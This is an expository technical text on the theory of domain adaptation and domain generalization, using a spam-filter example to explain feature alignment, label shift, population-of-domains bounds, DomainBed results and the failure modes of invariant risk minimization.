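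Unlabeled target data can again replace most of the labels. Suppose H contains a rule that classifies all new mail correctly, with every new message at least 0.2 from the rule's boundary. The learner can then discard the old messages in every box that contains no new mail and run ERM on the rest. The number of labels needed depends on the VC dimension of H and the overlap, but not on the number of boxes. However, with ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem's guarantee requires about 54 million unlabeled new messages for five features and about 600 trillion for ten.

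## Making source and target look alike in feature space

Two mailboxes almost never contain the same whole message, so the overlap that weight-ratio guarantees require is usually missing. A feature map g turns each message x into a shorter description z = g(x), and these descriptions may have the same distribution in old and new mail even if the two have no message in common. Features with this property are called *domain-invariant*. The bound err_S(h) + d + λ suggests choosing g to make the source error err_S(h) and d small, since both can be estimated without target labels.

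The best-known way to find such features is *domain-adversarial training*, which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. An encoder computes the features, a label classifier uses them to predict source labels, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. Training improves the domain classifier while pushing the encoder toward features that give accurate source labels but leave the domain classifier no better than chance. The aim is to make d small on the features.

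The method can work where reweighting is impossible. In one standard test, the source images are plain handwritten digits and the target images are digits laid over random color photographs, so no target image could occur in the source. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, earlier researchers reached over 55 percent accuracy with source labels alone, over 80 percent with unlabeled target images added, and over 95 percent with target labels.

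Alignment alone is not enough for low target error, because a map that sends every message to the same point makes the domains identical but destroys all information about the labels. Requiring low source error rules out that map, and much of the work on these methods assumed that the two conditions together would be enough.

### Two intervals mapped onto one

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave a counterexample on the number line. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. The rule that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right in both domains, so λ is 0 if H contains the intervals. Now let the feature map be

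g(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

This feature map shifts both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1 and spreads each evenly over it, so d is 0 for any class of rules. But inputs with label 1 land above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target, so the rule "1 if z > 1/2" has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. At every z except 1/2 the two domains have opposite labels, so any rule's output there is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The source and target errors of every rule on these features therefore add up to exactly 1.

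The bound still holds, because λ has risen from 0 on the inputs to 1 on the features. A rule applied to features is also a rule on the original inputs, so fixing the features shrinks the class of rules. *Support and Invertibility* proves that a smaller class cannot have a higher d or a lower λ.

Reflecting the source interval instead of sliding it would have worked. With g(x) = −x for x ≤ 0, label 1 lies below 1/2 in both domains, so one threshold classifies both perfectly. The two maps have the same source error and both align the domains perfectly, so the training objective has the same value for both, even though only the reflection works on the target.

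The same thing can happen when a method only has to choose between two features. In the spam example, links and unknown senders always go together in the old mail and never in the new, and links are the true sign of spam. Each feature occurs in half the messages of both domains and predicts the old labels perfectly, but the target error is 0 if the method keeps only the link and 1 if it keeps only the sender. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* contains a continuous version of this example. Alignment methods need a perfect invariant feature to exist, and one does here, but that isn't enough. No other method could do better at choosing between the features, since the data would be the same if unknown senders were the true sign.

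### When one domain has more spam

In both examples, spam (or label 1) is equally common in the two domains. When it isn't, perfect alignment does harm whichever feature map the training finds. Suppose half the old mail is spam but only a quarter of the new mail is. If the features have identical distributions, any filter that uses them marks the same share of both as spam. A filter that makes no mistakes on the old mail marks half of it, so it also marks half of the new mail and gets at least a quarter of the new mail wrong. Wu and colleagues use the same shares for photos of cats and dogs, and prove that the target error in such cases is at least the difference between the two shares. If the filter is imperfect, its error rates on the old and new mail add up to at least 0.25, because the share it marks in each domain differs from the true share by at most its error there.

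Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which we can define by a guessing game. Toss a coin to choose a domain, draw an example from it, and reveal only the label. The divergence J_Y is the average number of bits that the label gives about the coin. It is 0 if the labels are equally common in both domains and 1 if the label always identifies the domain. Let J_Z be the corresponding number when the features are revealed instead. If J_Y is at least J_Z, then for every rule on the features,

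err_S + err_T ≥ ½(√J_Y − √J_Z)².

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which the square root of this divergence obeys because it is a distance. We can go from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, from there to the predicted target labels, and finally to the true target labels. The first step is at most √err_S and the last at most √err_T, since a rule with few errors predicts each label about as often as it occurs. The middle step is at most √J_Z, because predictions that depend only on the features carry no more information about the domain than the features do. So √J_Y ≤ √err_S + √J_Z + √err_T, and the theorem follows because (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²).

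For spam shares of 1/2 and 1/4, J_Y is 0.049. Under perfect alignment J_Z is 0, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.024, about a tenth of the bound from the simple count. Even for shares of 10 and 90 percent, the theorem's bound is only 0.27, compared with 0.8 from the count. But the theorem needs only an upper limit on J_Z, so it also applies when alignment is imperfect. With J_Z at 0.01, the bound for the first pair of shares is still 0.007.

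Zhao and colleagues also prove that the bound still applies when each domain has its own feature map. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of labels and to a variant of the method in which the domain classifier also receives the predictions as input. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is 0 on the two intervals, because half the inputs in each domain have label 1. Similar label shares therefore remove one obstacle but don't fix the swapped labels.

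In 2019, Zhao and colleagues ran domain-adversarial training with small networks on three datasets of digit images that had different proportions of each digit. Target accuracy rose within roughly the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem, though other effects of long training could also cause a decline.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* varied the class shares directly by removing whole digits from the target but not the source. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as more digits were removed. But a new classifier, fitted to target labels on the same features, did almost as well as a network trained fully on the target. The features still held the information needed to label the target, but the rule learned on the source failed. The two intervals show the same pattern, since each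 has a perfect threshold on the features but in opposite directions.

### Covering the target instead of matching it

Wu and colleagues relax exact matching by requiring only that T(z) be at most (1 + β)·S(z) for every feature value z. This is equivalent to requiring a weight ratio of at least 1/(1 + β) on the features. If spam makes up 1/2 of the source mail and 1/4 of the target mail, a feature that separates spam from legitimate mail meets this condition for β = 0.5, so the condition allows a perfect filter, which exact matching rules out. A larger β, like a smaller weight ratio, weakens the guarantee when the source error is above zero.

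*Support and Invertibility* gives a bound in the same spirit. It assumes covariate shift on the original inputs, and for any cutoff ε above zero it limits the target error to the sum of three terms:

1. The reweighted source error, in which an example counts T(z)/S(z) times if S(z) is at least ε, and once otherwise.
2. The support gap, which is the total of T(z) − S(z) over the feature values where S(z) is below ε and T(z) is larger than S(z).
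3. The information loss, which is the rule's target error minus the error it would have if each feature value had the same label probabilities in the target as in the source.

Without the information loss, the target error would be the sum of T(z)·e(z), where e(z) is the rule's source error at z. Where S(z) is at least ε, reweighting gives these terms exactly. Elsewhere it gives S(z)·e(z), which is lower than T(z)·e(z) by at most T(z) − S(z). When the two domains are identical, the bound equals the source error, without the factor of three in the bound with d and λ.

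The learner can estimate the reweighted error and the support gap, but not the information loss. The information loss is 0 if g is invertible (different inputs always have different features), because covariate shift then carries over to the features. On the two intervals, g maps both −0.75 and 1.25, which have different labels, to 0.25. The rule "1 if z > 1/2" has a reweighted error and a support gap of 0, but an information loss of 1. Requiring g to be invertible would prevent this, but an invertible map cannot create overlap that the inputs lack. The paper only conjectures that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the loss grows as the map becomes less invertible.

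Coverage also does not determine which features training will find. Wu and colleagues observe that some feature maps satisfy their objective perfectly but still predict badly on the target. In 2019 they called it an open question how to guarantee that training finds the right one. Their theorem assumes that the features do not vary too sharply with the input, that inputs of the same class are connected, and that inputs of different classes are separated. Under these assumptions, it guarantees correct labels for a fraction of the target inputs that the source never produces.

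### What has to match

Zhao and colleagues offer a sufficient condition that avoids λ. Let f_S and f_T be the true labeling rules of the two domains. Then

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + d + min(dis_S(f_S, f_T), dis_T(f_S, f_T)).

They state this for any class H, but their proof applies d to regions where h and a true labeling rule disagree, so H has to contain f_S and f_T. Without this condition, the twelve alternating points are a counterexample. The threshold 0 has a source error of 0 there, d is 1/6, and both domains share one labeling rule, so the bound would be 1/6, but the actual target error is 1. With the condition added and features in place of inputs, the theorem implies that alignment works if the two labeling rules nearly agree on the features and H is rich enough to contain them.

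Tachet des Combes and colleagues assume *generalized label shift*, under which inputs with the same label have the same feature distribution in both domains, while the share of each label may change. Plain label shift makes the same assumption about the raw inputs, which is false when, for example, the source images are synthetic and the target images are photographs. Under generalized label shift, a rule that uses only the features has the same error on each class in both domains. If a spam filter of this kind misses 4 percent of old spam and wrongly marks 1 percent of old legitimate mail, its error on new mail is between 1 and 4 percent, whatever share of the new mail is spam.

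The learner can work out the share of spam in the new mail. If that filter marks 24.75 percent of the new mail, the true share p satisfies 0.96p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.2475, so p is 0.25. If half the old mail was spam, the learner can count old spam half as much and old legitimate mail one and a half times, which makes the old mixture 25 percent spam too. Aligning the new mail with this reweighted mixture no longer conflicts with the difference in shares.

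The learner can't check whether the classes match, because it has no target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that aligning the reweighted features is enough if the feature space divides into one region per label and the regions are the same in both domains. The two intervals don't meet this condition, because they are aligned without reweighting but their regions are swapped. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also prove that, when the source error is 0 and the reweighted features match exactly, generalized label shift holds if and only if the target error is 0, so assuming it in that case amounts to assuming that adaptation succeeds.

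Theorems from 2025 and 2026 mostly change what has to match across domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) extends the conflict between alignment and label shares to several training domains, and proposes aligning features within subspaces to avoid it. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) aligns features separately within each condition, which preserves real differences in how common the conditions are. However, the method must guess the conditions on the target, and according to the paper, the analysis alone does not guarantee a lower target error.

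Other work relaxes the label shift assumption. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the distribution of inputs within a class to change between domains, within limits set by a chosen family of functions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) shows that if generalized label shift holds for features that lose no information about the label, then the ratio of target to source probability for an original input and its label is a factor for the input times a factor for the label. The result also covers numerical labels, and it suggests estimating the two factors directly instead of searching for features.

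Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove how fast the error can fall with the number m of labeled source examples. Their method learns features from unlabeled inputs of both domains before it uses any labels. For two-dimensional features and the lowest smoothness their simplified rate covers, the excess loss shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. This rate doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, but the number of unlabeled inputs required does. With ten-dimensional inputs, the theorem requires at least m^7.5 unlabeled inputs, or 10¹⁵ for 100 labels. To get from source to target, the proof uses a lemma that assumes the features have the same distribution in both domains and each feature value has the same label probabilities in both. Every rule on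 the features then has the same error in both domains. In the example of the two intervals, the feature distributions match but the label probabilities differ.

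## Training domains drawn at random from a population

The guarantees for domain adaptation concern one source and one target, and most need a condition on that pair that the learner cannot check without target labels. A mail provider with many users can instead assume that its existing users and its next user are all drawn at random from one population. A filter that works for most of the existing users will then probably work for the next one. Formally, the population is a probability distribution over domains. The learner gets labeled samples from n domains drawn independently from the population, and the target is one more independent draw.

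*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) credits a 2011 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott with introducing this setting. According to *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025), the motivating problem in 2011 was flow cytometry, which measures several attributes of each cell in a patient's sample. Each patient's cells have their own distribution, so each patient is a domain. The learner might have to identify the lymphocytes of a patient whose cells no expert has labeled.

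### Two reasons for error

Let the *population error* of a rule be its average error over domains drawn from the population. For a filter, this is the chance of mislabeling a random message to a random new user. Suppose ERM learns from m messages from each of n mailboxes. The messages may not represent their mailboxes well, and the mailboxes may not represent the population well. Gouk and colleagues bound the two effects separately. For typical classes of rules, the expected population error of ERM exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most a constant times

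1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

The first term comes from the ordinary guarantee for a sample of mn messages. The second comes from applying the same guarantee to the mailboxes, with each mailbox treated as a single example and the rule's error on it replacing a single right or wrong answer. This works because the mailboxes are drawn independently from the distribution that defines the population error. The theorem is stated for covariate shift, but the proof doesn't use it, so the bound still holds if users disagree about what counts as spam. In that case, though, even the best rule in H may have high error.

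| Mailboxes (n) | Messages from each (m) | 1/√(mn) | 1/√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The last two rows both use a million messages, but the bound is about nine times smaller with 10,000 mailboxes than with 100. With 100 mailboxes, increasing the messages in each from 100 to 10,000 hardly changes the bound. Gouk and colleagues conclude that a learner facing new domains should use a simpler class of rules, or regularize more heavily, than the number of messages alone would suggest.

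Additional messages from the same mailbox can add nothing. Suppose each user receives messages from only one sender, whose familiarity score is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across users, and the correct threshold is 0.5 for everyone. All the messages in a mailbox then have the same score and the same label. The learner sets its threshold just above the highest score it has seen marked as spam. With ten mailboxes, this threshold is 0.09 too low on average, which gives an average population error of 9 percent, whether each mailbox holds one message or a million. With 100 mailboxes, the error is 1 percent. With n mailboxes, the error shrinks like 1/n, faster than 1/√n, because one threshold is correct for every user.

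### What the minimax result excludes

Gouk and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the *minimax* excess error, which is the smallest worst-case excess error, over all populations that satisfy covariate shift, that any learner that outputs a rule from H can achieve. For typical classes, this bound shrinks at the same rate as the upper bound for ERM, so no such learner can guarantee a faster rate.

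The proof combines two simple cases. In one, the population contains a single domain, so the learner has an ordinary sample of mn examples and the usual lower bound applies. In the other, every domain consists of one repeated example, as in the mailboxes with a single sender, so the learner has only n useful examples. Knowing which mailbox a message came from doesn't help in either case, so a method that compares mailboxes has no advantage there over one that pools them.

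The paper's claim that no method can significantly outperform ERM is accurate only for worst-case rates. If the Rademacher complexity of a class is proportional to 1/√k for k examples, the paper's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about ten, so the theorem does not rule out a method with several times less excess error than ERM. It also does not rule out methods that do much better on populations where comparing mailboxes is informative, provided they do no better in the two hard cases.

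Since the hard populations might seem unrealistic, Gouk and colleagues repeat the analysis for two narrower kinds of population. In one, no two domains are more than σ apart, where the distance between two domains limits how much any rule's error can differ between them. The excess error of ERM is then at most σ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√(mn). This bound is useful when there are few domains. For example, if every mailbox is a mixture of personal mail, newsletters and advertising, and each kind of mail looks the same everywhere, then a mailbox with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent is at most 0.1 from one with shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent.

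In the other setting, no example is more than ρ times as common in one domain as in another, so the weight ratio between any two domains is at least 1/ρ. The 1/√n term then disappears from the bound. Apart from a term that shrinks like 1/√(mn), the excess error is at most ρ − 1 times the training error of ERM. If some rule fits all the training mail perfectly, a large sample from a single mailbox is enough. If ρ is 2 and the training error is 10 percent, the guarantee allows an excess of 10 percentage points however many messages there are. In both settings, the lower bounds again show that no method can improve much on the rate of ERM.

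### Low error on nearly every domain

Population error can be low even when a rule does very badly for some users. In the example with one sender per mailbox, a population error of 9 percent means that the filter is wrong about every message for 9 percent of new users and right about every message for the rest. Dwork and colleagues therefore require the learner to find a rule whose error is at most τ on all but a small share γ of the domains in the population. They assume that some rule in H has an error below τ by a margin α on every domain, but nothing else about how the domains are related.

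The number of training domains needed depends on the *domain shattering dimension* G, the size of the largest shattered set of domains. A set is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some rule in H has error below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The definition follows that of the VC dimension, with domains in place of inputs and low or high error in place of the labels 0 and 1.

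Threshold rules have VC dimension 1, but they can shatter two mailboxes. Let τ be 0.3 and α be 0.1. Ann receives only legitimate mail, all with a familiarity score of 0.5. Half of Bob's mail is spam with a score of 0.3, and the other half is legitimate with a score of 0.7. Four thresholds produce all four combinations:

| Threshold | Error on Ann's mail | Error on Bob's mail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
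| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

Dwork and colleagues prove that G is at most a constant times V·log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension of H, and that G can be that large. A class that is learnable within one domain is therefore also learnable across a population if one of its rules does well on every domain. G can also be much smaller than V. Suppose the mailboxes fall into five groups, and every rule's error on each mailbox is within α/2 of its error on one typical mailbox in that group. Then any rule's errors on two mailboxes from the same group differ by at most α, so no rule can have an error below τ − α on one and above τ on the other. A shattered set therefore contains at most one mailbox from each group, and G is at most 5.

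The learner that achieves the guarantee is a variant of ERM. It picks the rule whose highest error on any training domain is lowest. Given enough data from each of n training domains, the share of domains on which this rule's error exceeds τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(G·log² n + log(1/δ))/n.

Halving the share of badly served users therefore takes only slightly more than twice as many mailboxes, whereas halving the 1/√n term takes four times as many.

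The lower bound matches this up to the factor log² n. Dwork and colleagues prove it with a two-worlds argument that uses domains in place of inputs. Most of the population's probability goes to a domain that every rule in H classifies perfectly, so it is uninformative. The rest is spread over G other domains, each in one of two versions, and no rule does well on both versions of the same domain. If the learner has not seen a domain, it can only guess the version, and it fails on that domain with probability at least 1/2. A learner therefore needs at least G/(16γ) training domains, or 63 if G is 10 and γ is 1 percent.

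This lower bound is slightly less general than the upper bound because it holds for an error limit somewhat stricter than τ, and its proof may have to add domains to the family. Without these additions, the result would be false for some families. For example, if no two domains share any inputs, G can be large, but a learner that knows the family can output a rule that is good on all of them without seeing any data. Dwork and colleagues also point out that G, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute.

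### Where standard training picks the wrong rule

Dwork and colleagues show with a small example why they do not use ordinary ERM. One rule has an error of 0.3 on every domain. Another has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half, for an average of 0.25. With enough data, ERM picks the second rule because its average error is lower. But if the goal is an error of at most 0.35 on nearly every domain, only the first rule meets it.

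The variant that minimizes the highest error picks the first rule as soon as the training data include one domain from the bad half. With seven training domains, the chance that they include none is 1 in 128. But the variant is sensitive to a single domain on which no rule does well. If the labels in one training mailbox are random, every rule has an error near 0.5 there, and the highest error no longer separates a filter that is excellent everywhere else from one that is wrong 40 percent of the time. The assumption that some rule does well on every domain excludes this case. If only the average matters, the second rule is the better choice and ERM correctly picks it, so the example doesn't contradict the results of Gouk and colleagues.

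### The DomainBed comparison

Gouk and colleagues wanted to explain an experimental finding from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared ERM with eight domain generalization methods on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time for testing, trained on the others, and gave every method the same network architectures and the same number of tuning attempts. They trained 45,900 networks in the study, which is known as DomainBed. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, whichever way they selected the final models.

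Several theoretical papers offer explanations for why ERM is hard to beat. Gouk and colleagues argue that ERM already has the best possible rate, and *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) concludes that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor under some conditions. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove that any learner needs a number of training domains that grows polynomially with 1/ε to come within ε of the best possible classifier. They attribute poor generalization to having too few training domains. On most problems in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), domain generalization methods lost less accuracy than ERM between seen and unseen domains, but ERM was still more accurate on the unseen ones. The paper hypothesizes that the extra penalties in these methods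 raise the error on all domains, including the training ones.

The theory is consistent with the finding but does not predict it. Four of the seven collections have only four domains each, so the learner trains on three, and a bound of 1/√3, or about 0.58, excludes almost nothing. Yet ERM labeled 85.7 percent of the unseen images correctly on one of these four collections, PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The tie also has an exception that does not show in the averages. On Colored MNIST, which violates covariate shift, a method that looks for invariance across domains reached 70.2 percent against 58.5 for ERM, though only when the researchers used labeled test data to select the models. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warns that test data may also have influenced the ranges of settings that DomainBed searches.

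### A handful of domains, or the wrong population

The population assumption has a practical advantage over the assumption that λ is small, because a provider with many mailboxes can test its consequences by training on some mailboxes and measuring the average error on the rest. With 1,000 held-out mailboxes, that average is within about 0.05 of the population error with 99 percent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality for averages of independent quantities. With three, the margin is 0.94, which is too wide to be useful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included a similar procedure for selecting models, which holds out each training domain in turn. On average, it chose worse models than testing on held-out images from the training domains.

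No amount of data from existing users can test whether the next user belongs to the same population. PACS is a doubtful fit for this setting, because no one drew its four picture styles at random from a population of styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic images to classify cartoons. They call the assumptions behind ERM and competing methods untestable.

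Even a user from the population may be of a rare type. If 1 percent of users hear only from half-known senders, a random sample of 100 mailboxes includes none of theirs 37 percent of the time. A filter that is wrong about all their mail adds only one percentage point to the population error, and it meets the goal of Dwork and colleagues if γ is 1 percent or more. A guarantee that also protects these users has to cover the worst domain. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* proves such a guarantee when an opponent chooses the test domain by reweighting known groups. ERM, possibly with added noise, is also minimax-optimal in that setting.

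If the old population contains no such users, adding more mailboxes from it does not help. The population's pooled mail then serves as the source in the two-worlds argument, and the thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 fit a million old mailboxes as well as they fit one.

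## Invariance across training domains

Training a spam filter on pooled mail from many users does not protect it against a new user unlike any of them, but comparing the users might. Suppose a forged return address indicates spam in every mailbox, while no single word does. A provider could then build its filter on the forged address alone, hoping that a relation that holds in every training domain will also hold in an unseen one, however much that domain differs in other respects.

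*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes this idea a training objective. A representation φ turns each input into features, and a rule w turns the features into a prediction. Let L_e be the average loss in training domain e. IRM chooses φ and w to

minimize Σ L_e(w∘φ), subject to: in every training domain, no other rule on the features φ has a lower loss than w.

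Without its invariance condition, IRM is the same as ERM. As *Against All Likelihood* (2026) explains, a learner that only minimizes training error has reason to use every available correlation, including those that hold in only some domains. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that, for the usual losses, the condition requires the average label given the same features to be equal in any two training domains where those features occur. Unlike the alignment methods, IRM allows features to be more common in one domain than in another.

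### Colored digits

The standard example uses images of handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Each image is red or green, and the relationship between color and label differs across domains.

| Domain | Shape agrees with label | Color agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 90% |
| Training 2 | 75% | 80% |
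| Test | 75% | 10% |

Color predicts the label better than shape in both training domains. ERM therefore uses color whenever the two indicate different labels, so its error is 15 percent in training and 90 percent at test.

Color alone fails IRM's condition because it predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time in one training domain and 80 percent in the other. Shape and color together also fail, because when they agree, the label matches them 96 percent of the time in the first domain and 92 percent in the second. Shape alone passes, and so does a representation that ignores the image. Kamath and colleagues prove that no other rule passes. Shape has the lower loss of the two, so IRM selects it and has an error of 25 percent in all three domains.

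### A target in which shape reverses

The two training domains show that the color relation varies, but they give no evidence about whether the shape relation will hold elsewhere. In another possible target, shape agrees with the label only 25 percent of the time and color 90 percent. Every combination of shape and color is as common there as in the test domain in the table, but each image's label probabilities are swapped, so any rule's error rates on the two targets add up to 100 percent. The shape rule has error rates of 25 and 75 percent, and the color rule 90 and 10 percent.

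This is a two-worlds argument with several source domains. Both worlds have the same labeled training data and the same unlabeled target images. Anyone who knows how people name digits will find the second target absurd, but that knowledge does not come from the data. IRM excludes the second target by assuming that a relation found in all training domains holds in all domains. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states this assumption and calls it the standard premise of invariant prediction.

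Kamath and colleagues give a condition that justifies the premise when the possible domains form a family indexed by a number θ, such as the date. It is enough that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and that every probability is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. An analytic function that is not constant takes different values at almost any two points, so every relation that varies across the family will differ between almost any two training domains. Continuity alone is not enough, because they construct a continuous family in which a relation holds in all the infinitely many domains with θ below 1/4 but fails at larger values. The colored digits form an analytic family if shape agrees with the label 75 percent of the time in every domain, but that restriction excludes the target in which the relation between shape and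 label reverses.

### What the practical penalty checks

IRM is hard to solve, because checking its condition means finding the best rule on the features in every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, has the network output a prediction φ(x) directly and minimizes

Σ [L_e(φ) + κ·(slope of L_e(w·φ) at w = 1)²],

where w is now a single number that multiplies all predictions and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if no common factor applied to the predictions would lower the loss in any domain. This is a much weaker requirement than IRM's, since it considers only one way of changing the rule.

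Kamath and colleagues show the gap on another pair of training domains. Shape now agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. Color agrees with it 80 percent of the time in one training domain, 75 percent in the other, and 10 percent at test. Labels are 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label.

| Rule | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
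| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM (shape only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with the strongest penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalized rule predicts about 0.96 when shape and color both point to label 1, and 0.29 when shape points to 1 and color to −1. The best predictions would be 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training domain, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The rule's predictions are too far from 0 when the two cues agree and too close to 0 when they disagree. In each domain these errors balance, so multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the error. The penalty is therefore zero, although the rule depends on color even more than the ERM rule does.

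Every rule in this table predicts the label that matches the shape, so each has 10 percent error in every domain. Only their confidence is harmed. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with these noise rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse. On the original colored digits, it had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. The example shows that the penalty does not enforce invariance, but it does not show that the penalty usually does harm.

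Exact IRM has two further problems. One is that several relations may be invariant but not equally useful. In another example from the same paper, either of two features gives an invariant rule. The second feature gives a lower loss in training domains where it varies a lot, but it is nearly useless in a domain where it almost always has the same value. IRM chooses by training loss, so it can choose the second feature. The other problem is that in finite samples, the shape relation differs slightly between domains even if the true relation does not, so probably no useful rule meets the condition exactly. When Kamath and colleagues changed the noise rates of three training domains by half a percentage point or less, the exact form of the penalty selected a rule that ignores the image.

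### More domains than unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many domains IRM needs in a simple model. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, some stable features and u unstable ones. All features follow normal distributions whose means change sign with the label. These means differ between domains only for the unstable features. The learner sees only a mixture of the features, but it has unlimited data from each of n training domains.

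If the mixing is linear and there are more training domains than unstable features, every linear representation that meets IRM's condition uses only stable features, apart from rare coincidences. If the number of training domains is at most the number of unstable features, and the means of the unstable features are linearly independent across domains, the best rule under IRM uses unstable features.

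Two unstable features can combine into one that looks stable across the training domains. Suppose there are two training mailboxes, every feature has variance 1, and spam and legitimate mail are equally common. For spam, the two unstable features average 3 and 1 in the first mailbox, and 1 and 3 in the second. For legitimate mail, the signs are reversed. The sum of the two features looks stable because it averages 4 for spam in both mailboxes and has the same variance in both.

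Suppose there is also one truly stable feature, with an average of 1 for spam. A filter that uses only this feature has an error of 16 percent. The best linear filter that meets IRM's condition also uses the misleading sum, and its error is about 0.1 percent in both mailboxes. For a new user whose unstable features average −3 and −1 for spam, that filter's error rises to 99 percent, while the filter that uses only the stable feature still has an error of 16 percent.

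A third training mailbox in which both unstable features average 1 would show that their sum is unstable, because the sum averages only 2 there. With two unstable features, a misleading combination exists when the points given by each domain's means for those features all lie on one line that misses the origin. Two points generally lie on such a line, but three generally do not. With u unstable features, the line becomes a flat surface of u − 1 dimensions that misses the origin, on which u points generally lie and u + 1 generally do not.

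This count improves on the one in the original IRM paper. With 10 stable and 1,000 unstable features, the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 1,001 domains, and the earlier theorem requires about 1,100. Both numbers far exceed the four domains of a typical benchmark. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have many more unstable features than domains.

### Rules that look invariant only near the training data

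Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the mixing is nonlinear, IRM with a penalty can accept a rule that is invariant only on the training data. Their construction draws a ball around the mean of the unstable features for each label in each training domain. The rule uses only stable features inside the balls and all features, as ERM would, everywhere else.

With 100 unstable features of variance 1, balls of radius 14 leave out fewer than one in ten million training examples. The rule therefore agrees with the ideal invariant rule on almost all the training data, and its penalty is close to zero. Suppose there are three training domains and the target's unstable means are at least 44 from the center of every ball. Then more than 99.9 percent of the target's inputs fall outside the balls, where the rule behaves like ERM. If the unstable features also reverse their relation to the label strongly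 enough, and the training domains are similar to one another, the rule's error on the target is above 97 percent.

The theorem shows that such a rule exists and that the objective does not exclude it, but not that training would find it, and a network's inductive bias may make this unlikely. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a survey, still lists the linear failure and a sharp loss of accuracy away from the training domains as weaknesses of IRM. The colored digits avoid the nonlinear problem because color has only two values and both occur in training, so a test image never falls outside the region that the training domains cover.

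### Pooled data without domain labels

These results all assume that the learner knows which domain each example came from. A provider that merges its users' mail into one file loses this information. Several methods try to infer the domains from the data, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this is impossible without a further assumption.

Lin and colleagues start their proof from the colored digits. When the two training domains are pooled in equal parts, shape agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and color 85 percent. Another pair of domains gives the same pooled data, but in that pair color agrees with the label 85 percent of the time in both domains, while shape agrees 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. Shape is the stable feature in the first pair and color in the second. IRM finds the stable feature in either pair if it has the domain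 labels, but without them the learner has identical data for both pairs. Lin and colleagues prove that a second set of domains, with the same pooled data but a different stable feature, exists whenever the unstable features are related to the label in the pooled data.

They also built both worlds from real digit images. In each test domain, the unstable feature matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

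| Method | Knows the domains? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, color stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |

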